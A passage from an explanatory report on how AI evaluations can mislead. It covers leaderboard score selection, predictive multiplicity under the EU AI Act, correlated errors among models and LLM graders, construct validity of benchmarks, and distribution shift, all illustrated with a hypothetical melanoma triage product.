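Singh and colleagues found that the site had let some companies test several versions privately and reveal only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google.

To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. By the formula, a 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes, and each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a company that can pick the higher score can rank higher by chance. If it entered 27 identical copies, the best would on average score about 20 points above the model's true level. Real versions also differ in quality, so their scores spread further.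 Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and their data end in April 2025. However, the benefit of choosing the best of several noisy scores follows from arithmetic, whoever points it out. They also found that companies with more models on the site received more of its users' questions, which can be valuable training data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

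The triage company could inflate its result in the same way by trying 20 versions of its software on one test set and reporting the best. To avoid this, it can choose a version using one set of photographs and then test only that version on new ones. An assessor should ask how many versions the company tried and which rivals it left out of the comparison.

### Being first and being good enough

Even the best product in a field may be too weak for its purpose. A leaderboard does not show this, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two models' scores. If every model on the site became worse but its chances against the others stayed the same, the leaderboard would not change.

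Suppose a health service needs software that catches 95% of melanomas at a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the company's product catches 70% and its four rivals catch between 58% and 68%, it leads the market but still misses 30 melanomas in every 100. In a stronger market, the company's product might catch 96% and the leader 98%, so the product would trail the leader but meet the requirement. It may also raise fewer false alarms, work better on dark skin, or run on the doctor's phone without sending photographs to a server.

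A model that performs far worse than others is harder to justify, because the AI Act ties the required accuracy partly to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". On a plain reading, "generally acknowledged" refers to what the field accepts, not the latest leaderboard record. An approved device with the same purpose would be a better comparison than a research model that nobody has tried in a clinic.

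A company that relies on the state of the art has to show how it looked for comparable products. Its file should give the date of the search, the products it found, and which of them it could not test and why. The company also needs to justify, independently of the comparison, the level of accuracy that patients require.

### When equally good models disagree

In the example of the two products, the models' scores differed by one point, but they gave different answers on 100 of the 1,000 photographs. For those 100 patients, the advice depended on which product the surgery had bought. A single company faces the same problem during development, because it could have trained many other models about as accurate as the one it sells. Researchers call this problem predictive multiplicity.

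In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure it. They start with the most accurate model available, $g_0$, and collect all models of the same type whose accuracy falls short of it by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, g : \text{acc}(g) \ge \text{acc}(g_0) - \varepsilon \,\}$$

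For each person *x*, they count how many models in this set give each of two possible answers, $n_0$ and $n_1$. The conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority:

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1}$$

If 60 of 200 models would reject a job applicant and 140 would accept, the conflict ratio is 60/200, or 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if 140 rejected and 60 accepted. The ratio ranges from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a ratio of 0.3 does not mean the majority has a 30% chance of being wrong.

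A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people in a dataset whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. If five patients have ratios of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45, the δ-ambiguity is 80% at δ = 0, 40% at δ = 0.2 and 20% at δ = 0.4. At δ = 0, a patient counts as disputed even if only one model disagrees.

Nobody can list every possible model of a complex type, so Frohnapfel and colleagues train a sample. They vary the settings, the random starting point and the training data (for instance, by resampling it with replacement). They then keep the models that are accurate enough.

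They first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right result. They generated four clouds of points, two of which overlapped and had opposite labels. The labels were therefore random for half of the points, and an ideal set of models would split evenly on them. The models were decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions. When they trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points, the trees gave similar answers even where the labels were random, which hid much of the conflict. A set of only 200 trees, each trained on 800 points resampled from the 8,000, came close to the true pattern.

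The experiment also illustrates the danger of choosing the model with the highest test score. On such data, no model's expected accuracy can exceed 75%, because it can do no better than chance on half of the points. The best of thousands of trees nevertheless scored 78.2% on the test by luck, and its score would probably fall on new points.

The second experiment used the American Community Survey, a large US household survey, to predict from 13 characteristics whether people in California had a job. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 trees in each of six ways. Training every tree on the same 7,000 people again revealed the fewest conflicts. Drawing a new set of 2,800 or 4,200 people from that sample for each tree revealed about as much conflict as training each tree on 7,000 new people, and even revealed more people with a conflict ratio above 0.4.

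The best tree was right about 77.6% of the time, compared with 53.1% for always giving the more common answer. The tolerance was ten percentage points, so a tree that was right 67.6% of the time counted as comparable, although it would make 700 more mistakes per 7,000 people. Conflict with a clearly worse model is a weak reason to doubt a good one. Repeats with two other types of model used a tolerance of only two points, and varying the training data still uncovered more conflict.

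Frohnapfel and colleagues also checked their sampling against an algorithm that can list every near-best decision tree of a simple kind. On data about criminal reoffending, the algorithm found more than two million trees, and about 52% of people received a different prediction from at least one of them. With a sample of 500 trees trained in the ordinary way, the figure was about 48%. The sample therefore missed few of these people, at least for this simple type of model.

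A high conflict ratio is a reason to distrust an answer, but a low ratio is only weak evidence that the answer is correct, because the models can all make the same mistake. For example, if the training photographs include hardly any melanomas on dark skin, all 200 models may classify such a melanoma as harmless, which would give a conflict ratio of 0.

### Does the Act require accuracy for individuals?

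Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that providers give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each person they use the system on. For the triage software, the company could supply a small set of alternative models with the main one. A doctor who saw that 60 of 200 models disagreed with the advice to reassure a patient could refer the patient anyway. The company would have to choose the conflict ratio that triggers a warning, and test whether the warnings catch enough missed melanomas to justify the extra referrals.

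They argue that such a tool could help providers meet existing duties, because Annex IV and Article 13 mention accuracy or performance for "specific persons". But they quote these provisions without the words that follow, "or groups of persons".

The full phrase can support their reading. It mentions groups separately, so "specific persons" ought to mean something else, most obviously individuals. This makes good sense for some systems. For example, an employer that uses face recognition to admit staff could measure how often the system fails for a particular employee, who passes the camera every day.

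For most systems, however, the provider must write the documentation before it knows who the individuals will be. A patient's mole either is or is not a melanoma, so a single patient has no accuracy rate to report. Article 13 also requires the information only "when appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues summarise the documentation duty as covering relevant persons or groups, and do not infer a duty to assess every individual. For the triage system, the more natural reading is that the company must report accuracy for groups of patients, such as elderly people or people with dark skin.

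A conflict ratio would measure agreement rather than accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that the Act does not specify how to select the individuals, and that parts of their proposal go beyond current duties. The tool has a stronger legal basis as a way to inform doctors of the system's limitations and help them oversee it. An assessor could welcome it on those grounds, but could hardly reject a product for lacking it.

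### When models agree

A company might also use agreement as evidence that its answers are right. If its software and two rivals all call a mole harmless, the conclusion seems safer than if only one does. How much safer depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the three is right 90% of the time and there are two possible answers:

| | Errors independent | Errors identical |
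|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 90% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 10% |

With independent errors, unanimity is almost proof. With identical errors, the second and third models add nothing. Real models fall in between, and for two of them Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors:

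$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases will both be wrong on 1% of cases if the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0, and on 3.7% if $\rho$ is 0.3.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

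Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA. It works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from each model's accuracy. It can also use the probability a model assigns to each answer. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, their CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher CAPA with models from other developers.

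Wrong answer keys may explain part of this trend. If the key is wrong and several good models give the correct answer, they all appear to make the same mistake. But newer studies also find shared errors on tasks where wrong keys are less likely to explain all of them. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Chen had calculated from the correlations between pairs of models that all 67 would fail on only about 2%.

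Comparing models in pairs doesn't show how often they all fail together. If three models are each wrong on 10% of cases, and every pair is wrong together on exactly 1%, as if their errors were independent, all three could still be wrong together on anywhere from zero to 1% of cases. The upper end is ten times the 0.1% expected from independent errors. A company that relies on unanimous answers should therefore count how often all its models fail together.

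The common precaution of choosing models from different companies may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, partly with probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family, so a company choosing a second model as a check should look first for accuracy.

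Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, both must have made a mistake. In their example, the two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test proves the six errors but cannot detect the other four, where the models are consistently wrong. Triage software that gives each photograph a single score cannot produce such a contradiction, so the method would not detect any errors it shares with another model.

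Majority voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

A model can also give the same answer repeatedly and be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a difficult science test. When at least 80% of the answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement predicted correctness in all the settings studied, but only weakly. Agreement can help a company decide which cases to check first, but the company should still have experts check a random sample of the unanimous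 ones.

### Models as graders

Shared errors are most harmful when one model grades another's output. Developers often use language models as graders because they cost much less than experts. The triage company, for example, might use one to assess the referral letters its software drafts.

A grader that marks answers by comparing them with its own can score a weaker model above a stronger one if the weaker model shares its mistakes. For example, a grader might be wrong on ten of 100 questions. Model A answers 80 correctly and makes the same ten mistakes as the grader, plus ten others. The grader accepts the shared mistakes, so Model A scores 90. Model B answers 95 correctly, including the ten that the grader gets wrong. The grader rejects those ten correct answers, so Model B scores 85.

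Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models as graders. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In a study by Goel and colleagues, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice questions with known answers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. When a larger Qwen model graded their written answers to such questions, it marked 71% of the small Qwen's as correct but 67% of Llama's. Across the study's nine graders and 39 models, graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

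A panel of graders reduces the problem less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If *k* graders have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. Adding more similar graders could never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of the same quality would almost always have been right. On another set of sentences, the best single grader was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the answers counted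 as shared errors may be defensible readings.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking graders against known answers separately for each model they mark, because the bias depends on both the grader and the model. The triage company would need doctors to grade a random sample of letters from its own software and from each rival, including letters that the AI graders all approved. It could then estimate the graders' bias for or against each product and correct the scores before publishing a ranking.

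## Does the benchmark measure what the intended use requires?

A company could measure the wrong thing even if it corrected its graders' bias, tested its rivals fairly and used thousands of photographs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Skill at triage can't be observed directly either, so testers have to infer what the software will do for patients from its answers to particular cases.

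### From a score to a claim

The triage company might argue from its test result to its brochure like this:

1. The software classified 850 of these 1,000 photographs correctly.
2. It would classify about 85% of similar photographs correctly.
3. It can tell which of a general practitioner's patients need a dermatologist, and how soon.
4. It does this well enough for doctors to use it as the company intends.

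Only the first statement is a test result, and each of the others needs its own evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) calls for stronger evidence as the gap widens between what testers measured and what they claim. For example, testers can directly measure accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, but to support a claim about "mathematical reasoning" they need to define the term and use indirect indicators.

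The company can generalise from these photographs to similar ones only if they were sampled from a population it can describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. If the software always gives the same answer to the same photograph, its benchmark accuracy here is exactly 85%. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 82.8% to 87.2%, because another 1,000 photographs might be easier or harder.

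With chatbots, the variation between runs adds another source of error. If testers collect *K* answers to each of *n* questions, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions in the chance of a right answer, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between answers to the same question. Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time on 200 questions. One always gets the same 160 right, while the other has an 80% chance on every question. With one answer per question, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points for both. With ten answers per question, it falls to 0.9 points for the inconsistent chatbot but stays at 2.8 for the consistent one, because repeating the same questions doesn't show how it would do on new ones.

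The two chatbots would also cause different problems in use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur unpredictably. It reports tests of 14 AI models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability, which included consistency and robustness, improved only marginally.

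Moving from photographs to the job in general practice takes more evidence. The test has to cover the range of cases and decisions in the job, which is called content validity. Its results should also agree with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses these two requirements with a latent factor model, which in its standard form is:

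$$x_{mj} = \lambda_j\theta_m + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

Model *m*'s score on test *j* depends on its unobserved ability ($\theta_m$), how strongly the test reflects that ability ($\lambda_j$), and an error term for everything else ($\varepsilon_{mj}$). If scores and ability are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. Tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

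Suppose the scores of 20 skin-lesion products on two melanoma tests correlate at 0.72. If their melanoma scores correlate just as strongly with their scores at telling dog breeds apart, the melanoma tests may mostly measure general skill with images. Even a correlation specific to skin can mislead if both tests use photographs from the same clinics and so have the same gaps.

AI safety benchmarks do not always measure safety specifically. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a study in which many popular safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

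The most useful evidence shows whether test scores predict results in use. The company could test several versions of its software on the photographs, then run them in clinics without showing doctors the output, and check whether the versions with higher scores miss fewer melanomas. In the chatbot study described earlier, results on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how well real people would do.

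Whether the software does the job well enough depends on its role and on the pass mark, which a benchmark score can't settle.

### What a set of photographs leaves out

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators record whether a benchmark measures an ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts the outcomes they care about. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, wrote this advice for language models, but it is equally useful for skin-lesion software.

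Suppose the company tests its software on a public collection of close-up photographs. Dermatologists took them in specialist clinics, curators removed the blurred ones, and each has the label "melanoma" or "not melanoma".

| Part of the intended purpose | What the collection offers |
|---|---|
| Recognising melanoma in a sharp photograph | A direct measurement |
| Recognising other skin cancers | Nothing, as they count as "not melanoma" |
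| Clearing the warts, cysts and insect bites that general practitioners see | Few examples, as dermatologists mostly photographed suspicious lesions |
| Choosing between urgent referral, routine referral and reassurance | Related evidence only, as the labels are diagnoses |
| Declining to grade an unusable photograph | Nothing, as the curators removed such photographs |
| Helping a doctor who knows the patient's history | Nothing, as no doctor takes part |
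| Keeping reassured patients safe | Nothing, as nobody followed the patients up |

Squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer other than melanoma, can spread and usually needs prompt treatment. If the collection includes 50 of these cancers and the software labels them all "not melanoma", all 50 answers are correct according to the answer key. But if the software recommends reassurance whenever it detects no melanoma, it would wrongly reassure 50 patients with cancer.

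A comparison with dermatologists on the same photographs wouldn't fill these gaps. The dermatologists would have answered the same narrow question, so a tie would only show that the software was as good as they were at separating melanomas from everything else.

The company can fix some of these gaps without a clinical trial. It can ask doctors to agree on the right referral for each diagnosis and score the software against that. It can also add ordinary harmless lesions and unusable photographs to the benchmark. To measure effects on doctors and patients, it needs a study in which they take part. It would also have to check whether the results hold for phone cameras and other groups of patients.

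### Right answers for the wrong reason

Even when a benchmark contains the right cases, a model can score well without the skill the intended use requires. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the training images of collapsed lungs showed one. When the researchers excluded images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

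Training adjusts a model towards whatever predicts the label, including features that have nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. If the test set is a random part of the same images, those features will predict the label there too.

Suppose 80 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung in a test set have a chest drain. A model that detects only drains would have a sensitivity of 80%, but it would miss all 20 patients without one. Those are mostly patients whom doctors have not yet treated and who most need the diagnosis.

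A radiologist with 80% sensitivity would have the same score as this model, so comparing their overall scores would not reveal the difference. Agreement with other models might not reveal it either, because models trained on similar images could have learned the same shortcut.

Skin photographs could contain shortcuts of their own. If dermatologists draw ink around suspicious moles before removing them, the triage software may learn that ink means melanoma. The company can test for this by cropping the ink out of the melanoma photographs and adding ink to photographs of harmless moles. If the answers change, the software was relying on the ink. The company should also report accuracy separately for photographs without ink, rulers or other marks, although this won't find shortcuts nobody has thought of.

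A model can use some cues outside the mole without taking a shortcut. Sun-damaged skin around the mole, for example, indicates a higher risk of cancer in general practice as well as in the test. A cue is a problem when it is absent from the setting where the model will be used or means something different there.

### Exams written for people

Developers often test language models on exams made for people. A medical student who passes an exam on skin cancer can almost certainly also hold a conversation, notice when a question makes no sense and ask for help. Examiners don't test these abilities because they can assume that candidates have them. A model may get the same mark without having these abilities, so its mark is weaker evidence of what it can do.

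Examiners also choose questions to suit human limits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A person who can solve the problems could also solve them with larger numbers, given time. But language models were known to struggle with larger numbers, so their AIME scores did not predict how they would do on those versions of the problems.

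Exams for people rarely repeat a question in different words, since someone who understands one version will normally understand the other. But language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Princeton researchers found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make AI agents fail.

The questions that are hardest for people may not be the hardest for models. NIST analysed the answers of 22 language models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that the difficulty levels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may also have misjudged the difficulty for people. But if the order of difficulty does differ, an examiner can't assume that a model that answers questions that are hard for people will also answer ones that are easy for them.

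Eriksson and colleagues cite researchers who argue that bar exams give too much weight to what language models are good at, and that answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. The second point applies to human lawyers too, but people usually have to complete supervised training as well as pass exams. A model that has only passed the exam has no equivalent record.

Exams are still useful for finding gaps. A model that lacks the information that melanoma can grow under a fingernail isn't ready to advise patients about their nails. A failure is therefore often more informative than a pass, unless the exam's format or answer key caused it.

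The triage company would have the same difficulty with a photo quiz for trainee dermatologists. A trainee who does well on the quiz would recognize a picture of a tattoo, but the software might grade the tattoo as a mole. The company could add such pictures to test whether it does.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

Several teams have examined how often benchmarks have these weaknesses. In the largest of these audits, Bean (who also led the chatbot study), Kearns and others searched six leading conferences for articles on language-model benchmarks. They used an AI model to screen 2,189 candidates, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that met their criteria.

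Most of the 445 articles (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

These percentages describe what benchmark developers reported, and whether developers discuss validity doesn't settle whether their benchmark is valid. The reviewers also had to use judgment. On 46 articles that two of them coded, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a form of kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

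Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend that developers define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, choose representative items and analyse the errors, among other steps. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. A claim about "logical reasoning" would need more support, since the problems also test reading and arithmetic. An assessor therefore can't approve a benchmark once for every purpose, because its validity depends on the claim it is used to support.

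*BetterBench* (2024), an earlier audit by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, assessed how well benchmarks are made. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, from 0 for ignoring a criterion to 15 for fully meeting it. Average scores were 10.7 for design and 6.1 for implementation. For 14 benchmarks, the developers had neither repeated the test on the same model nor reported statistical uncertainty, and 17 had no simple script for reproducing the published results. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, had the lowest overall score, 5.5.

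Reuel and colleagues did not judge construct validity, because that would require experts in each field. A lesion collection with excellent documentation could therefore score well in their audit even if it omits most of what a general practitioner needs.

Eriksson and colleagues took a broader view and reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They group the criticisms under nine headings:

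- poor collection, labelling and documentation of data
- weak construct validity
- neglect of social context and of what users need
- narrow scope, with most tests in text and in English
- commercial and competitive pressures
- gaming of results, including training on test questions
- benchmarks that become standard through habit and citation
- saturation as models improve
- risks that nobody has thought to test for

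Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 study that compared clinical benchmark datasets with the tasks medical practitioners said they wanted AI for. Most of the datasets did not meet the practitioners' needs, and none covered the tasks they most urgently wanted help with. A company that tests its product on whatever dataset is available may therefore be testing a task that few doctors need help with.

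Because Eriksson and colleagues selected publications that criticise benchmarks, their review can't show how common each problem is. They conclude that benchmarks are unsuited to being the only, or even the main, source of the assurances that policymakers want. They work for the Commission, which Article 15(2) requires to encourage the development of benchmarks, but they write in a personal capacity.

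*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks with EU obligations, using the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The code lists capabilities and tendencies that providers of the most powerful models should evaluate. An AI model sorted 194,955 questions from the six benchmarks into the code's categories. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

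On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could fall into more than one category. Only five questions in the whole collection concerned autonomy, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research.

The counts are a rough guide. MMLU contributed 115,700 questions, but its test has only 14,042, so the total evidently includes practice questions. Prandi and colleagues also classed many ordinary knowledge questions as tests of hallucination, because a wrong answer is a false statement. The zeros apply only to six general benchmarks, and developers can test dangerous capabilities with separate, specialised evaluations. The audit still shows that a developer can't meet the code by reporting scores on these popular benchmarks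 alone.

The triage software falls under the rules on high-risk systems, not the code, but the company can use the same method by listing every task in the software's intended purpose and counting the test cases for each. A set of 5,000 photographs would be weaker evidence if none of them tested the decision to reassure a patient.

### Why benchmarks remain useful

None of these audits offers a proven replacement for benchmarks. Expert judgment, the obvious alternative, varies from expert to expert. The eight pathologists disagreed on almost half of the lesions they reviewed. An expert's overall impression of a product is also hard for anyone else to check, whereas outsiders could find the wrong labels in ImageNet and the faulty questions in the physics benchmarks because they could inspect the tests.

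Benchmarks are also easy to repeat. The company can run every new version of its software on the same photographs overnight and learn whether the update has made it worse. It couldn't recruit 20 dermatologists for each update. A fixed test also lets a hospital compare products under the same conditions, which separate studies by competing companies rarely allow.

A benchmark with imperfect validity can still be good enough to reject a product. If the software misses a third of the melanomas in sharp, well-lit photographs, the company has little reason to expect better in a busy surgery. The International Network similarly describes automated tests as useful for screening, alongside periodic human review. But it warns that automating the grading can lead evaluators to test abilities that a computer can easily score instead of the ones they care about. It therefore advises checking automated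 scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

NIST takes a similar position in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces its draft guidance of January 2026. NIST says benchmarks can be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but can't meet every evaluation objective. Under the draft, evaluators first define their objective and choose a benchmark to suit it, then run the test and report the results. A company that starts with a popular benchmark and then looks for a claim it could support would be taking these steps in the wrong order.

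NIST has since published a more general draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that need to combine several kinds of test. An organisation starts with its own objectives and builds a set of tests to produce evidence on each. The triage company could use stored photographs to measure recognition, a reader study to measure the effect on doctors' decisions, and follow-up of reassured patients to count missed cancers.

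This guidance is voluntary, and much of it concerns language models. NIST also has not settled how to establish validity. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on a NIST research blog, still lists construct validity and the prediction of real-world performance among the field's open questions. In November 2026, NIST also opened a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on measuring "uplift", the improvement in people's performance when they use an AI system.

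## Does the score hold when data or conditions change?

Suppose the triage company's software catches 90% of the melanomas in a benchmark that fits the job. The benchmark's photographs came from two hospitals and were taken with three models of phone. A year later, doctors in another country are using newer phones on patients whose skin is darker or more sun-damaged. The software may not catch 90% of the melanomas in their photographs. Researchers call a difference between the test data and the data a system is used on a distribution shift. It can make a comparison with experts or rival models unreliable as easily as it can any other score.

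### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be a photograph and *y* the correct answer, melanoma or not. Statisticians can split the joint distribution of the two in either of these ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | A seaside surgery sends more photographs of sun-damaged skin, but any given photograph is as likely as before to show a melanoma |
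| Prevalence | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Melanomas are rarer in general practice than in a specialist clinic, but look the same |
| Concept | $P(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $P(x)$ | Pathologists widen the definition of melanoma, so some lesions that used to count as harmless no longer do |

Real changes often affect both the input data and what the data indicate. For example, a new phone camera changes how the photographs look, and may also change what a certain shade of brown indicates.

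Covariate shift can lower the total score even if the software does as well as ever on each type of patient. Suppose the software catches 95% of melanomas on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If nine in ten melanomas in the test are on light skin, its sensitivity is 93.5%. In a city where half are on dark skin, its sensitivity falls to 87.5%. The company could have predicted this drop only if it had measured sensitivity separately for each group.

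Prevalence shift changes what a positive result means. If π is the share of patients with the disease, the share of positive results that are right is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

For a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 1,000 patients would give these results:

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
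|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Cases found | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Negative results that are right | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The company can work this out for any surgery without a new test, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may change, because the lesions seen in general practice also differ from those seen in a specialist clinic.

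A risk score needs a similar correction. If software trained on data from a clinic where 20% of lesions are melanomas gives a lesion a 30% risk, the odds are 0.43. To convert them for a doctor's surgery where 2% of lesions are melanomas, the company multiplies by the ratio of the two background odds, (0.02/0.98) / (0.2/0.8), or 0.082. The result is odds of 0.035, or a risk of about 3.4%. Without the correction, the doctor would see a risk almost nine times too high.

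A cut-off chosen on one dataset can also fail on another. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses a video model's internal activity to judge whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. When the classifier was applied to another benchmark without retraining, it was right in 13.8% of cases with the old cut-off and 86.8% with one chosen on the new data.

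That improvement is less impressive because only 13.1% of the new cases were positive, so a classifier that labelled every case negative would have been right 86.9% of the time. The old classifier could still rank cases, scoring 0.738 on a second benchmark, close to the 0.787 of a classifier refitted to the new data. A company entering a new country may therefore need local cases with known answers to reset its cut-off, even if its software still ranks lesions well.

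### Stable in what respect, and against what?

In its overview of tests for neural networks, the international standards body ISO (2021) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No product can meet this definition, because some inputs, such as a completely black photograph, contain nothing for software to grade.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) split robustness into two questions. The first, "robustness of what", is which aspect of performance has to remain stable. For a video filter that protects children, it might be precision, because showing a harmful video is worse than hiding a harmless one. For software that detects shoplifters, it might be recall. The second, "robustness to what", is which changes the system has to withstand.

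The triage company has to answer both questions. In dim light, its software might flag more lesions, so sensitivity rises while specificity falls. A doctor could call the software robust or fragile, depending on which figure matters more.

Tamponi and colleagues also separate natural changes, such as blur or a new group of patients, from adversarial ones, which someone designs to mislead the system. They compare two studies of medical image software. In one, researchers tested software for detecting kidney cancer on tissue slides against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained software to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American ones. Both groups measured the change in AUROC, but an assessor could learn almost nothing from a good result in one study about the risk examined in the other.

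The draft third part of ISO's series on neural networks counts resistance to deliberate attacks as robustness, but the AI Act places it under cybersecurity. A provider that follows the draft should therefore report results on deliberate attacks separately from its other robustness results.

### What each test can prove

| Test | What the company does | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
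|---|---|---|---|
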